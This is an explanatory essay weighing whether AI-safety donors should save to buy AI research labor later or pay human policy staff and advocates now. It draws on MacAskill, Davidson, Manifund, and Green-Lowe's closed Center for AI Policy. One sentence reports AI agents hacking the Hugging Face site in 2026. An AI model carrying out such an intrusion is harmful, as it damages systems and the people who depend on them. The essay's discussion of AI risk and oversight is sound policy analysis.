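# Can AI research labor replace human policy and advocacy work?

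## What policy work consists of, and why funders ask whether AI can do it

Policy work is everything people do to shape laws, rules and official decisions, from research and legal drafting to meetings, testimony and public campaigns. Advocacy is the part aimed at getting a particular decision made, by lobbying officials or mobilizing the public. In AI policy, nonprofits do much of this work with money from foundations and wealthy donors, and their largest expense is usually staff. AI systems can now do some of the same research, analysis and writing. This is AI research labor, and the buyer pays for it as computing time instead of salaries.

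A funder who wants the arrival of advanced AI to go well can therefore choose when to spend. A donor with $1 million could pay five policy staff for a year, at $200,000 each including overheads, or invest the money and buy AI labor in a few years, when that labor will probably be better and cheaper. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought lean toward waiting. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems doing AI research make AI progress much faster. Manifund's reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, recommends spending now, in part because it matters so much who leads the American government during that period. Donors can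 also do some of each, and a sensible split might differ from one kind of policy work to another.

### How much money, and who holds it

Most of the new money is tied to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker that began funding AI safety about ten years ago. In a July 2026 discussion published in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he put the philanthropic assets tied to the two companies at perhaps $400 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving away $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than 10% of total US charitable giving. Berger was responding to a widely read May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the assets at $370 billion, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion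 philanthropy boom*.

The largest single block belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times gives a figure of $167 billion for the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that the total includes rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares, which explains most of the gap. The foundation has given away very little of this wealth so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026, or 0.6% of those assets. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", which covers model safety, the protection of young users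 and preparation for biological threats.

Anthropic's part of the total is spread among many more holders. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Including founders' and employees' pledges, roughly 20% of the company's shares are meant for public benefit, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). That would be about $300 billion. Added to the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, it exceeds Berger's July figure, which predates both the listing and the fund.

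All these sums depend on the share prices of two companies. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Assuming the number of shares stayed the same, the founders' promise was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and $131 billion at the close. The difference is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving is on track to give away in all of 2026.

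Estimates also differ because nobody knows how fast the donors will give. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thought in the discussion with Berger that the usual figures might be far too high or far too low. In earlier waves of new wealth, he said, the rich gave away 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year, compared with $40 billion at the 10% Ransohoff assumes. Private foundations need to pay out only 5% a year. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. But donors who believe that AI will bring general abundance within 10 or 20 years have a reason to hurry, since fewer causes may need charity afterward. Reich's upper range was an extra $50 billion to $100 billion a year. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American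 Philanthropy?*, is wary of the large numbers because of the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their fortunes.

Some of the waiting is involuntary, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Others may prefer to hold their shares. Would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A donor who keeps AI shares and gives later is already following the saving strategy, perhaps without having decided to, and has the whole sum invested in one company. The organizations that hope for the money remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 wiped out a large source of grants for AI safety.

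None of these estimates shows how much will go to AI policy. Coefficient Giving's $2 billion for 2026 must also cover global health and animal welfare, and Smith quotes Berger as having "basically no idea" what Anthropic's individual donors will do. If 1% of $40 billion went to AI policy, that would be $400 million a year. Anthropic has said that the Public Benefit Fund's shares will not go to lobbying or political donations, so a campaign for a new law could use that money for part of its work at most.

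One reason for private donors to fund this work, according to Berger, is that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people who have it. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. When AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving had helped to start and had granted $36 million the previous November. Reich gives another reason for donors to fund policy work. Public treasuries hold vastly more money than any philanthropist, so the backers of a successful experiment usually have to persuade a legislature to take it over.

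Funders are interested in AI labor because skilled people are scarcer than money. According to Asterisk, the new capital could support the equivalent of 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and will arrive faster than existing organizations can absorb it. There are not enough experienced policy staff to fill that many teams. An organization that cannot find another good analyst can still buy more computing time, and the shortage would matter much less if AI could do the analyst's job.

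### A campaign for outside testing

An example shows what the analyst's job is and what surrounds it. Suppose that a nonprofit with a dozen staff wants Congress to pass a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to let independent testers examine each model and report their findings before its release. This campaign is invented, but real groups have similar aims. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, an advocacy group that plans to work with Republicans, Democrats and independents for transparency about AI models, a federal framework for governing AI, controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

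The campaign's work divides into ten tasks. The first is *monitoring*, which produces a running record of bills, hearings and company announcements that the campaign's leaders must trust enough to act on. *Analysis* produces a report on what outside tests can detect and how they might fail. Technical experts and the specialists on congressional staff must find the report sound. *Modeling* estimates the proposal's effects, such as what the tests would cost a developer and how many weeks they would add to a release. Government and company economists will check the assumptions. *Drafting* turns the idea into legal text, including the threshold at which a model counts as one of the most capable. The legislature's lawyers must be satisfied that the text works, and then a legislator must adopt it.

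The campaign then has to take its proposal to other people. *Briefing officials* produces a short memo and a conversation, and the aide must believe the briefer and think the meeting was worth having. *Building a coalition* produces a joint position, which the head of each member organization (such as a consumer group, a union or an association of security researchers) must sign and then defend when someone proposes an awkward amendment. *Testifying* puts a statement and answers on the public record of a hearing, if the committee invites the witness and its members take the answers seriously.

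*Mobilizing citizens* produces calls, letters and full seats at public meetings. It works only if citizens are willing to take part and legislators' offices believe that the messages come from real constituents. *Electoral work* produces endorsements, advertising and volunteers for candidates who favor testing, and voters decide whether to elect them. US tax law bars charities from supporting candidates, so a separate organization has to do this work, funded by donations that don't qualify for a charitable deduction. If the law passes, an agency must still write the detailed rules. *Following the law's implementation* produces comments on those rules and reports on whether developers obey them. The agency must take these seriously for them to have an effect, and so must the courts if a developer sues.

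The tasks do not follow a fixed order. An aide may mention during a briefing that the committee's chair will never accept a threshold based on computing power, and the drafters have to start again. A union may join only if the law protects employees who report problems, which requires new text and probably new analysis. The division into ten tasks is therefore a convenience, and one person in a small nonprofit often does four or five of them in a week. Monitoring, analysis, modeling and drafting mostly produce documents, which a reader can check. The other tasks also depend on a person or organization taking some action, such as signing a letter, appearing before a committee or casting a vote.

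### Substitutes and complements

Economists call one input a substitute for another if it can take the other's place, as margarine can for butter. They call it a complement if it makes the other more useful, as bread does for butter. A cheap supply of a substitute reduces the need for the other input, while a cheap supply of a complement raises the other's value.

The distinction affects how a director should spend the money AI saves. Suppose the testing campaign spends $1 million a year, of which $600,000 goes to monitoring, analysis, modeling and drafting and $400,000 to everything else. If AI labor cuts the cost of the first four tasks by 90%, to $60,000, the director has $540,000 to reassign. If better analysis can replace meetings, because officials will follow a good enough report whoever sends it, the director should buy even more analysis and hold fewer meetings. If better analysis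 makes each meeting more productive, the director should hire people to hold more of them. Both effects can occur in the same office. Software that replaces a junior analyst may also make an hour of the senior lobbyist's time worth more, because the lobbyist now brings figures for the legislator's district to every meeting.

### Production, acceptance and timing

Disputes over whether AI can do policy work often conflate three questions: whether AI can produce the work, whether the audience will accept it from an AI, and whether it can arrive in time. Saved money can replace a person on a given task only if the answer to all three is yes, and the answers may well differ across the ten tasks.

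Whether AI can produce the work depends on the quality of its output. Specialists can assess this by grading an AI system's analysis of the testing bill and an experienced analyst's without knowing who wrote which. Current models already do much of the campaign's research and writing, and a funder considering waiting cares most about how good they will be in two or five years.

Policymakers may not accept AI work even when its quality is high. A committee aide may rely on a memo partly because its author will be there next year and would lose their reputation over a serious mistake. A hearing needs a witness with standing, meaning someone whom law or custom accepts as entitled to speak on a matter and answer for what they say. But an aide might trust a machine's comparison of two bills more than a lobbyist's, because the lobbyist has a client. Acceptance also depends heavily on whether a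 known expert has checked and signed what the AI system wrote.

Timing matters to funders because legislatures act in policy windows, limited periods when a decision can be influenced. An election, a crisis or a bill under consideration can open one. If Congress settled the testing law in 2027, even excellent AI labor in 2030 could help only to amend it or monitor its enforcement. If Congress delayed the law until 2030, a donor who had waited might have far more money and far better tools. But the campaign may also need things that take years to build, such as an aide's trust in a particular lobbyist or a coalition's habit of working together, and a donor who waits until 2030 may not be able to buy them then.

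## The case for saving money to buy AI labor later

A donor who waits will miss some policy windows, but might be able to do so much more later that the loss is worth accepting. MacAskill and Davidson make the general case for waiting in an informal conversation about early-stage research, which Forethought published on July 30, 2026. They deny that donors must spend their money before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. They prefer giving during the intelligence explosion, mainly because of how much the money could grow first and the kind of labor it could then buy.

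### Returns of 10 to 100 times

If AI systems take over much of the work that people are now paid to do, a large share of the income that goes to wages could go instead to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centers. Share prices would already reflect this if most investors expected it. MacAskill and Davidson think most investors don't, which would leave room for very large gains. A tenfold gain over four years is 78% a year, and a hundredfold gain is 216%. After a tenfold gain, money that would have paid five policy staff could pay fifty, even if AI labor became no cheaper in the meantime.

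A hundredfold rise from its listing price, the top of that range, would make Anthropic worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. An intelligence explosion might create an economy large enough to support that price, but an ordinary technology boom would not. So the biggest returns come in the futures where AI labor is most abundant.

The reverse is also true, which makes a crash worse for the saver than the odds suggest. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their main competitors are to lose perhaps 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, though the commenter would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of 8%, which is small next to a tenfold gain. But a crash would probably mean that AI had improved more slowly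 or earned less than investors hoped. The saver would then have a fifth of the money and no AI workforce to spend it on, and would have to hire people after all. According to another comment, this may be fine because funding is worth much less in such a world. That seems reasonable for emergency research on AI safety but less convincing for legislation, since a slowdown would give Congress more years to pass a testing law and a campaign could use the money throughout.

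### Workers without a hiring bottleneck

High returns would be of limited use if funders had ten times as much money to spend on the same few hundred experienced analysts. An organization that doubles its budget has to recruit and train new people and find managers for them, and its output may not double for years. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems that can substitute for human workers would remove this bottleneck. Once one system can do a good analyst's job, a buyer with enough computing power can run a thousand copies the same day.

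In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already estimated how fast this workforce might grow. They estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability falls by roughly a factor of 10 each year, while the computing power for running models grows by a factor of 2.5. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers near the frontier of ability to grow 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They note that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, at first cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and that by March 2025 a faster and better model cost about $0.04. The saving applies to a fixed level of ability, so a donor who always wants the best model available will get more for the money each year but won't necessarily pay less.

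When thinking becomes cheap relative to everything else, MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions do. A government research agency may need a year or more to change its budget, and in that time a donor with cash ready could commission work that nobody could previously have afforded. MacAskill and Davidson would direct AI labor toward fields they want to advance ahead of others, which they call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include biodefense, information security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI models. They also mention neglected fields that need little beyond thought, such as population ethics and social choice theory, which examines how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

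These are all research fields whose results can mostly be written down and checked. Extending the argument to policy work takes a further step, because a testing law needs legislators' votes as well as research. Cheaper computing will not increase the number of legislators or the hours they have for meetings.

One risk of saving is that a donor who intends in 2026 to spend a fortune on the public good may want something else by 2032. MacAskill and Davidson consider ways for donors to bind their future selves, such as irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a conversation published in October, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. According to Manifund, MacAskill has suggested that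 "some aligned AI" could take over the running of a foundation. Whoever runs the foundation would need to know when to stop saving. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people agree in advance on a clear sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. They have public decision-makers in mind, but a foundation could write the same test into its constitution.

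### How much money AI labor could absorb

The larger the donor, the stronger the case for saving, because existing organizations can use only a limited amount of money. AI safety nonprofits spend roughly $1 billion a year. Suppose that donors have $100 billion for the field, a quarter of the sum that Berger mentioned for all causes. If they doubled the field's budget and funded it at $2 billion a year for ten years, they would still have $80 billion, without counting investment returns. The second billion each year would also achieve less than the first, since funders have already backed many of the best projects and the people best suited to the work. AI labor is one of very few things donors might be able to spend tens of billions of dollars on. Nobody yet knows whether that money would be well spent, because someone must still choose the AI researchers' questions and judge their answers.

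This surplus is also a reason to spend more today, even for a donor who is sure that AI labor will be a great purchase. Giving away an extra 1% of a fortune now means buying 1% less AI labor later, however much the investments grow. If AI labor also has diminishing returns, the labor forgone is the least valuable part. Yet 1% of $100 billion would double the whole field's present budget. A donor who expects others to contribute a lot of new money has a further reason to spend sooner, because money is scarcer now than it will be then.

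So the disagreement is about how much to save. In a draft that Manifund saw before publication, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund puts the figure at 30% to 50%. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million over about three years. The annual payout rule would require US private foundations to give more than that.

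MacAskill's low figure also reflects his view that some futures in which humanity survives are enormously more valuable than others, as Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, explains in a comment on the forum copy. If that is right, steering toward the best of these futures could matter more than preventing extinction, and donors may see more clearly how to do so once the intelligence explosion is under way. Donors who worry mainly about whether humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI have less reason to wait, because their money has to take effect before the danger passes.

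### Exceptions that the savers accept

MacAskill does not propose that donors stop giving. Manifund quotes an estimate from the conversation that good opportunities available now are "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". MacAskill distinguishes between ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now on things that will let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time, and thinks the last will often look best. Such spending could fund a team that learns to manage AI researchers, or a policy group that will know which officials to call when the explosion starts.

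MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $50,000 can give it all to the best project they know of without fully funding it, whereas someone with $10 billion soon has to fund weaker projects. MacAskill and Davidson discuss several other reasons to doubt the case for waiting. New money may crowd out the saver's, a richer world may offer worse opportunities for philanthropy, and spending too much may attract grifters or distort a field.

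MacAskill's more basic worry is that the whole argument might fail if large-scale giving depends on learning that has to happen in the real world, one step after another. Under a law on outside testing, for example, testers have to examine a model, the developer has to release it, and people have to use it for some months before anyone can tell whether the tests caught the failures that mattered. The legislature can then improve the law, and the cycle repeats. A thousand AI analysts could study each round in an hour and propose excellent amendments, but they could not shorten the months between rounds. A donor who funded two rounds before the explosion would enter it with knowledge that a donor who had only saved could not quickly buy.

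### What cannot be left to later AI systems

In their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving nearly every problem except AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to superintelligence. But they accept that some work should wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today will help only until the AI arrives, when its results will far exceed those found by hand. The paper is therefore useful for deciding what a saver can safely postpone, particularly since MacAskill helped make both arguments.

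Some dangers will come before the AI that could manage them. A political faction or a company's leaders could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country, and they would then own the more powerful systems built afterward. Saved money could not buy a better outcome at that point, because those in power would decide what AI labor could be used for.

In other cases, the chance to prevent a danger comes well before the danger itself. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that may determine how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten the process much. Officials also need years to learn a subject. Elections and appointments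 run on fixed schedules, so whoever holds office when the intelligence explosion begins may remain in office throughout.

There are also bargains that people will strike only while they don't know who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having it all. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to sign. Similarly, nearly everyone in a country might now agree to rules that stop any small group from seizing the government, but the groups with a real chance of seizing it will later resist those rules.

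Even good AI advice may go unused. Procurement and privacy rules can keep officials from using the best models, and officials who have access may not trust the models. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. People can start changing the rules and building trust now. Otherwise, a donor might buy a lot of excellent policy analysis in 2030 that few people in government are able or willing to read.

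Rapid technological progress makes these delays more serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year Congress would see twenty years' worth of new technology while keeping its usual recesses, committee calendars and elections. They compare this to living through the last hundred years with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI labor would help people understand what was happening, but decision-makers would have very little time to use that help.

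### What the testing campaign would postpone

A saver advising the testing campaign would first postpone the work that resembles the hand search for drugs. The campaign could put off its most ambitious *analysis*, such as a 200-page study of every way an outside test might fail, because a later model could probably do it better in a day. Detailed *modeling* of the law's effects on the industry could wait too. The campaign would still need a short report and a credible cost estimate for any bill moving now, and it would have to finish *drafting* the text by the time a legislator wants it. *Monitoring* would also have to continue, because the campaign can't respond to a hearing in 2027 if it only starts following Congress in 2030.

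*Following the law's implementation* is the task best suited to saving. It comes after the law passes, and it could involve reading thousands of pages of test reports from every developer each year. A donor could reasonably set money aside for this and expect AI to do most of the reading. *Mobilizing citizens* might wait until a vote is near, and *testifying* depends on when a committee holds its hearing.

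By MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning, the saver should pay for the remaining tasks now. *Briefing officials* gives them time to learn about AI before they have to make decisions in a hurry, and *electoral work* affects who will be in office. *Building a coalition* may take as long as negotiating an institution. Their paper also includes the law itself, listing mandatory testing before release, tied to conditions for release, among the sensible regulations that could slow development at its fastest. They add that such rules would probably need international agreement to be effective, because otherwise the rules could favor countries that ignored them. Negotiating that agreement would also have to start early.

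Postponing the rest would not save the campaign much. If AI has already cut the cost of monitoring, analysis, modeling and drafting to $60,000 a year, stopping all four would free only that much. As AI gets better at producing documents, a donor gains less by delaying them. Any large saving would have to come from the $400,000 that pays for everything else, and even the savers have good reason to fund much of that now.

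A donor with $10 billion can also afford to fund the campaign and still save for AI labor. Three years of the campaign would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of the $500 million that such a donor would give by the end of 2029 if they followed MacAskill's estimate. The argument for saving is stronger once the donor has funded the best twenty campaigns, because the twenty-first would have less experienced staff and a director trying to meet the same congressional aides as the others.

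## The case for paying people now

In an essay Manifund published on August 7, 2026, Carol N thinks large donors should spend six to ten times as much by the end of 2029 as MacAskill suggests. For a donor with $10 billion, that would be $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million. Carol N accepts that AI shares may rise enormously before then, but argues that most donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own those shares, so they would all get richer at the same time.

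### Returns that every donor earns

Carol N imagines a donor whose $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, they will have $10 billion. By then, however, people whose wealth is now locked up in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will be giving too. Carol N puts their giving at $100 billion a year at today's prices, which the same tenfold rise would turn into $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would be 1% of that. Their share falls from 50% to 1% because so many more people will be giving, and a higher return wouldn't help because it would multiply everyone's money equally.

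In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk (2025) reasoned similarly and considered drawing on savings to give more that year. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion for Anthropic, its employees' donations could have added billions of dollars to the available funding.

Carol N's numbers probably exaggerate how much the patient donor's share of funding would fall. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* gives a fairly conservative estimate of about $50 billion a year in new giving across all causes, but $1 billion could be half of a year's funding only in a small field such as AI safety. If a tenth of Carol N's $100 billion went to that field, the patient donor would still supply about 9% of its money.

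The example also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the total. This is roughly true if each doubling of a field's funding achieves about as much as the previous doubling. But results might instead rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. In that case, if one unit is what $1 billion achieves on its own, Carol N's figures imply that giving $1 billion now adds 0.41 units and giving $10 billion later adds 0.16. If AI has made the work ten times cheaper by then, the later gift adds 0.50 units, slightly more than giving now. So Carol N's argument is strongest for work that AI cannot make cheaper, such as a campaign for outside testing, which competes for the time of a limited number of congressional aides. More spending by everyone doesn't increase the time those aides have.

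One commenter on Manifund's essay doubted the high returns, arguing that anyone who could foresee them so easily should start a trading firm. That may be right, but Carol N's point holds even if the returns are high.

### Learning to give, while people are in charge

MacAskill already supports spending now that would help a donor give more effectively later. Carol N replies in Manifund's essay that ordinary grants do much the same thing. A grant to a new policy group pays for a year's work, during which the group learns what it is good at, its staff learn to trust one another and outsiders begin to take it seriously. The donor also learns which grants worked. Carol N doubts that donors do well when they move quickly from small gifts to huge ones, and names the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who did this.

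Carol N also objects that the saving strategy ends with handing AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars and asking them to solve alignment, which sounds to Carol N like letting AI take over. Carol N argues that donors should spend while people still have some power, and expand the good uses of AI while people can still control it. A saver could answer that someone who owns AI systems and directs their research has not given up control. But the saver's plan works only if that control lasts until the money is spent. If people lose control in 2029, money saved for 2030 will be useless, whereas a testing law passed in 2027 might have helped to prevent the loss.

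### Money that only some donors can give

Supporters of early giving also argue that the first people to describe a problem often set the terms everyone else uses to discuss it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on "situational awareness", for example, spread the idea that AI development is a race between countries. The testing campaign would find it easier to define what counts as an independent tester before developers' lobbyists have promoted their own definition.

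Who gives the money can matter as much as when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation because it needs to be credibly independent of the companies it evaluates. Many of the groups that Coefficient Giving supports want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder. A dollar from another donor can therefore let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Federal law limits each person's direct contributions to a candidate to about $7,000 per election cycle, so a thousand modest donors can give a candidate more directly than one billionaire can.

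Tax law also creates a shortage of money for lobbying. Groups that lobby heavily usually register as 501(c)(4) organizations, whose donors get no charitable deduction, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot support them. A former advocacy worker's best guess is that direct advocacy gets 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, with a range of 1% to 15%. Donors who are saving to give later may lose the option of funding lobbying or elections if they commit the money by handing it to an independent foundation.

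### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2025 that AI policy already had more research than it could use. He went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of US organizations that favored some kind of AI regulation and sorted their staff by job title, dividing managers and support staff between research and advocacy. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

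Green-Lowe left out government employees, most academics, people working on technical safety and his own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Researchers also do some advocacy. If each spent a tenth of their time on it, half as effectively as a specialist, the original ratio would fall to about 2.8. Green-Lowe offered to share his list only case by case, so outsiders cannot easily check his quick judgments, but errors in them would have to be very large to reverse the result.

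Green-Lowe's argument for changing the ratio of researchers to advocates is mostly arithmetic. He assumes that research helps to pass a law only by making advocates more effective. With 56 advocates, one more researcher would have to make them all 1.8% more effective to achieve as much as one more advocate. With a thousand advocates, 0.1% would be enough. He thinks most AI governance research has far less effect than this, because it discusses risks in general or proposes ideas that nobody turns into legal text. He listed eleven proposals that researchers had published, often years earlier, but that no one had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

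Green-Lowe's meetings also suggested that officials lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a legislator's district office asked for material explaining what a data center is. AI could write that explanation in seconds, but somebody first had to learn that the office needed it.

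The assumption about research is too strong, because a regulator can read a good report without meeting an advocate. Still, AI research labor will mostly add to the kind of work the field already has more of.

Based on the same count, Carol N's target looks hard to reach through policy staff alone. Spending $3 billion over three years at $200,000 a person per year would employ 5,000 people, about 90 times as many advocates as Green-Lowe found, so most of the money would have to go elsewhere. Carol N mainly suggests spending it on elections, and the essay puts spending on the 2026 campaigns at $20 billion.

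### Green-Lowe's answers to those who would wait

Green-Lowe thinks the case for some outside check on the most advanced models is already clear, though some funders doubt that anyone yet knows which policies would help. His group's model bill would have required private audits and allowed a small government office to block a release if the audit was inadequate. He estimated the cost at $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million. The 0.1% is an assumption, but a chance a hundred times smaller would still be worth $10 billion. However, a law that gave false reassurance might do harm. Green-Lowe also sees no reason to expect drafting to get easier, because the technology keeps changing faster.

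Others worry that the field does not yet know how to advocate well and will only provoke opponents. Green-Lowe replies that people learn advocacy by doing it, and that any serious bill will attract opponents anyway. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists. Many work mainly on other subjects, such as privacy, but at least one would notice a bill that takes months to pass.

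A third cause of delay is that few people with political experience also understand AI risk. Green-Lowe would recruit them through headhunters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary, and with multi-year funding. An experienced lobbyist with a mortgage is unlikely to join a group that may run out of money in six months.

In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support could produce working regulations by about October 2027. Without that support, advocates might first need three years to build a movement, and companies would not change their behavior until 2030. On that timetable, a campaign that started in 2030 would not change companies' behavior until about 2035.

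### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe published these arguments while trying to keep his organization, the Center for AI Policy, open. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, its launch announcement, had already described it as short of funding. The center started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and reached its full team of ten in January 2025. In under two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

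In 2024, the Center for AI Policy found it easier to raise money than to hire. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each employee and about one hour to raise the money to pay that person for a year. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Then funding fell by more than half, and eight institutions and individual donors turned the group down. With a budget of $1.6 million a year and about $150,000 in the bank, it ceased most operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept only a confidential review service for legislation and a network that trains young advocates.

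The organization was partly to blame. According to a former research fellow, it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early.

Green-Lowe got no specific criticism from the funders. Some told him that other grants looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against supporting his group. Funders tend to hold advocacy to a higher standard than research, because bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a flawed law, while a bad report usually just wastes money. Green-Lowe also suspected bias. He counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and only five political experts among the staff of five large AI safety funders. He may be right, but when eight well-informed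 funders all decline, an outsider has reason to suspect a real weakness that nobody wants to describe in public.

Early donors paid for those 406 meetings, but the meetings lost much of their value when later donors stopped funding the group. Keeping the group open until the end of 2029 would have cost about $7 million at its existing budget. Reopening it would cost roughly $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least about $900,000 in total, and most of the staff would be new. A donor who wants experienced people in place for a vote in 2030 therefore has to fund them through the years when no legislation passes.

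### Interested advocates, mistaken laws and faster organizations

People who want donors to spend now often hope to receive some of the money. Green-Lowe was asking readers to rescue his employer, and Carol N suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own program, in which selected individuals choose the grants. Donors should discount such recommendations somewhat, especially claims about how much a favored group could usefully spend. The point about rival donors' wealth is easier to trust because anyone can check the arithmetic.

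Early advocacy could also lead Congress to pass a bad law. Green-Lowe focused on Congress partly because it seldom repeals laws, which is an advantage only if the law is good. His model bill identified advanced models partly by the computation used to train them, and he conceded that this measure might make no sense by 2028, though the bill did create an office to update the thresholds. Congress could also make such a law expire unless it votes to renew it, but that would give opponents another chance to defeat it. Teaching officials how AI works carries much less of this risk because it doesn't commit anyone to a threshold.

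AI may also shorten the time it takes to build an organization. At the Center, Green-Lowe ran the phone interviews, wrote the hiring tests and drafted the funding applications while also editing the model bill. An AI system could do much of that work, and a new group in 2030 might open in weeks with three people instead of ten. That would cut some months from Green-Lowe's five-year timetable, but most of that time goes to volunteers persuading their neighbors, bills waiting in Congress and agencies giving companies time to comply.

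## The case that cheap AI makes human advocates more valuable

MacAskill and Carol N disagree mostly about when donors should spend. A third view concerns what donors should buy once analysis is cheap. Its supporters expect AI to do most of a campaign's desk work, making success depend increasingly on the remaining work, such as meeting officials, holding a coalition together and appearing in public. If they are right, even a donor who waits until 2030 and can then buy excellent AI labor should spend much of the money on people.

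People who do this work for a living tend to agree. Hensel (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Public Affairs*, argues that credibility matters more when anyone can generate content instantly. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes an expert who would "rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages". Advocates have an interest in believing that AI makes them indispensable, but the way they use AI fits that claim so far. In a March 2026 survey of 213 American political consultants, 83% used AI at work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier (Campaigns & Elections, *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here's How*, 2026). In a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals, 77% used AI to increase production and about two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring, but only 23% used it to target voters (Campaigns & Elections, *A New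 Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*).

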